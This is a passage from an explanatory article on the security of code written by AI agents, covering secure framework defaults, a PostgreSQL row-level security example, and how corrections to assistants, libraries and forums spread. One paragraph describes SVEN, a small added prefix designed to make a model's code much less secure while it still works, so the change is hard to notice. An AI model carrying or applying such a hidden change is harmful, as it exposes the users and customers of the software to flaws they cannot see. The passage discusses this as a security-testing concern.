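Each extra library brings other people's code into the program. Andročec cites research showing that an average package on npm, the main registry for JavaScript, implicitly trusts 79 other packages and 39 maintainers. Using a safe function built into the language or framework avoids some of this risk.

### When nobody mentions security

An agent that builds a whole application has to decide how logins, sessions and databases will work. If the request doesn't mention security, the agent's choices and the framework's defaults determine how safe the application is, and often nobody reads the relevant code.

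In Ong and Vikati's exploit tests, the same agents did much better with the framework that provides more automatic protections. In Jost and colleagues' experiment, nearly every program, whether or not it was written with Gemini's help, let another website send requests as a logged-in user. A framework that blocks such requests by default protects the program even if nobody thinks of the danger.

Databases show how a default can expose private data without breaking the application. Some hosting services let an app's web pages query a database directly, using a key that every visitor's browser can read. The database must then decide which rows each visitor may see. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, these row-by-row restrictions are off unless someone turns them on:

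```sql
-- Insecure here: every visitor can read every order
CREATE TABLE orders (customer text, address text);
GRANT SELECT ON orders TO visitor;

-- Safe: visitors see no rows until a rule allows it
ALTER TABLE orders ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
```

Suppose an agent builds a shop with the insecure version. Its page requests only the current customer's orders, so the developer sees nothing wrong when testing it. But anyone can take the key from the browser and use it to request every customer's address.

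If the hosting service turned the restrictions on for every new table, the page would show no orders. The agent would notice the failure and have to write a rule. This default would turn a hidden security flaw into a visible bug, which agents are much better at finding. But the agent might then write a rule that lets everyone see everything, just as Android developers replaced the standard certificate check to stop an error. A secure default works best when the error message explains how to continue safely.

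Users have to turn on some protections themselves. *GitHub for Beginners*, for example, tells them to open a settings page and turn on CodeQL scanning, which then checks new code and proposed changes and also runs periodically. Turning it on automatically would reach people who never open that page, but it would also produce more false alarms and use more computing time.

### How far a correction spreads

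A correction reaches different programs depending on where someone makes it:

| Place of the correction | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Forum answer | Code that later readers find there | Earlier copies and other pages |
| Search ranking | Pages that later searchers see first | The pages themselves and earlier copies |
| Model or filter | Later output from the updated tool | Accepted code and output from older models |
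| Library | Programs that install the new release | Programs that keep the old release |
| Hosting service | Apps to which the service applies the change | Apps hosted elsewhere |

A company can correct a hosted assistant much faster than volunteers can correct a forum. When GitHub added its filter to Copilot, Bitdefender reported that the update would start reaching users that week. Stack Overflow's users had repaired hardly any of the old insecure snippets that Jallow and Bugiel checked. The assistant's users also receive corrections without having to look for them or know about them.

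An update that makes an insecure pattern more common would reach everyone just as quickly, which makes mistakes more serious. SVEN's second prefix is a small addition that can make a model's code much less secure. He and Vechev designed it so that the code would still work, which makes such a change hard to notice. A company therefore needs to test security before every update, including updates meant to improve something else.

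Companies can't update every model this way. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can go on using the old version, and a business may keep an older hosted model because its other software depends on it.

Updating an assistant doesn't change code that developers have already accepted. Suppose, with invented figures, that an assistant has put 1,000 insecure copies into software and adds 100 more each month. An update that halves the rate would leave 1,600 copies after a year, compared with 2,200 without it. The original 1,000 would remain until somebody found and repaired them. Few of the projects that Akhoundali and colleagues notified about insecure code fixed it.

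A company can improve a model's defaults for all its users at once, but an agent working in a project full of old security flaws may still follow the code it finds there, as agents did in Sun and colleagues' experiments.
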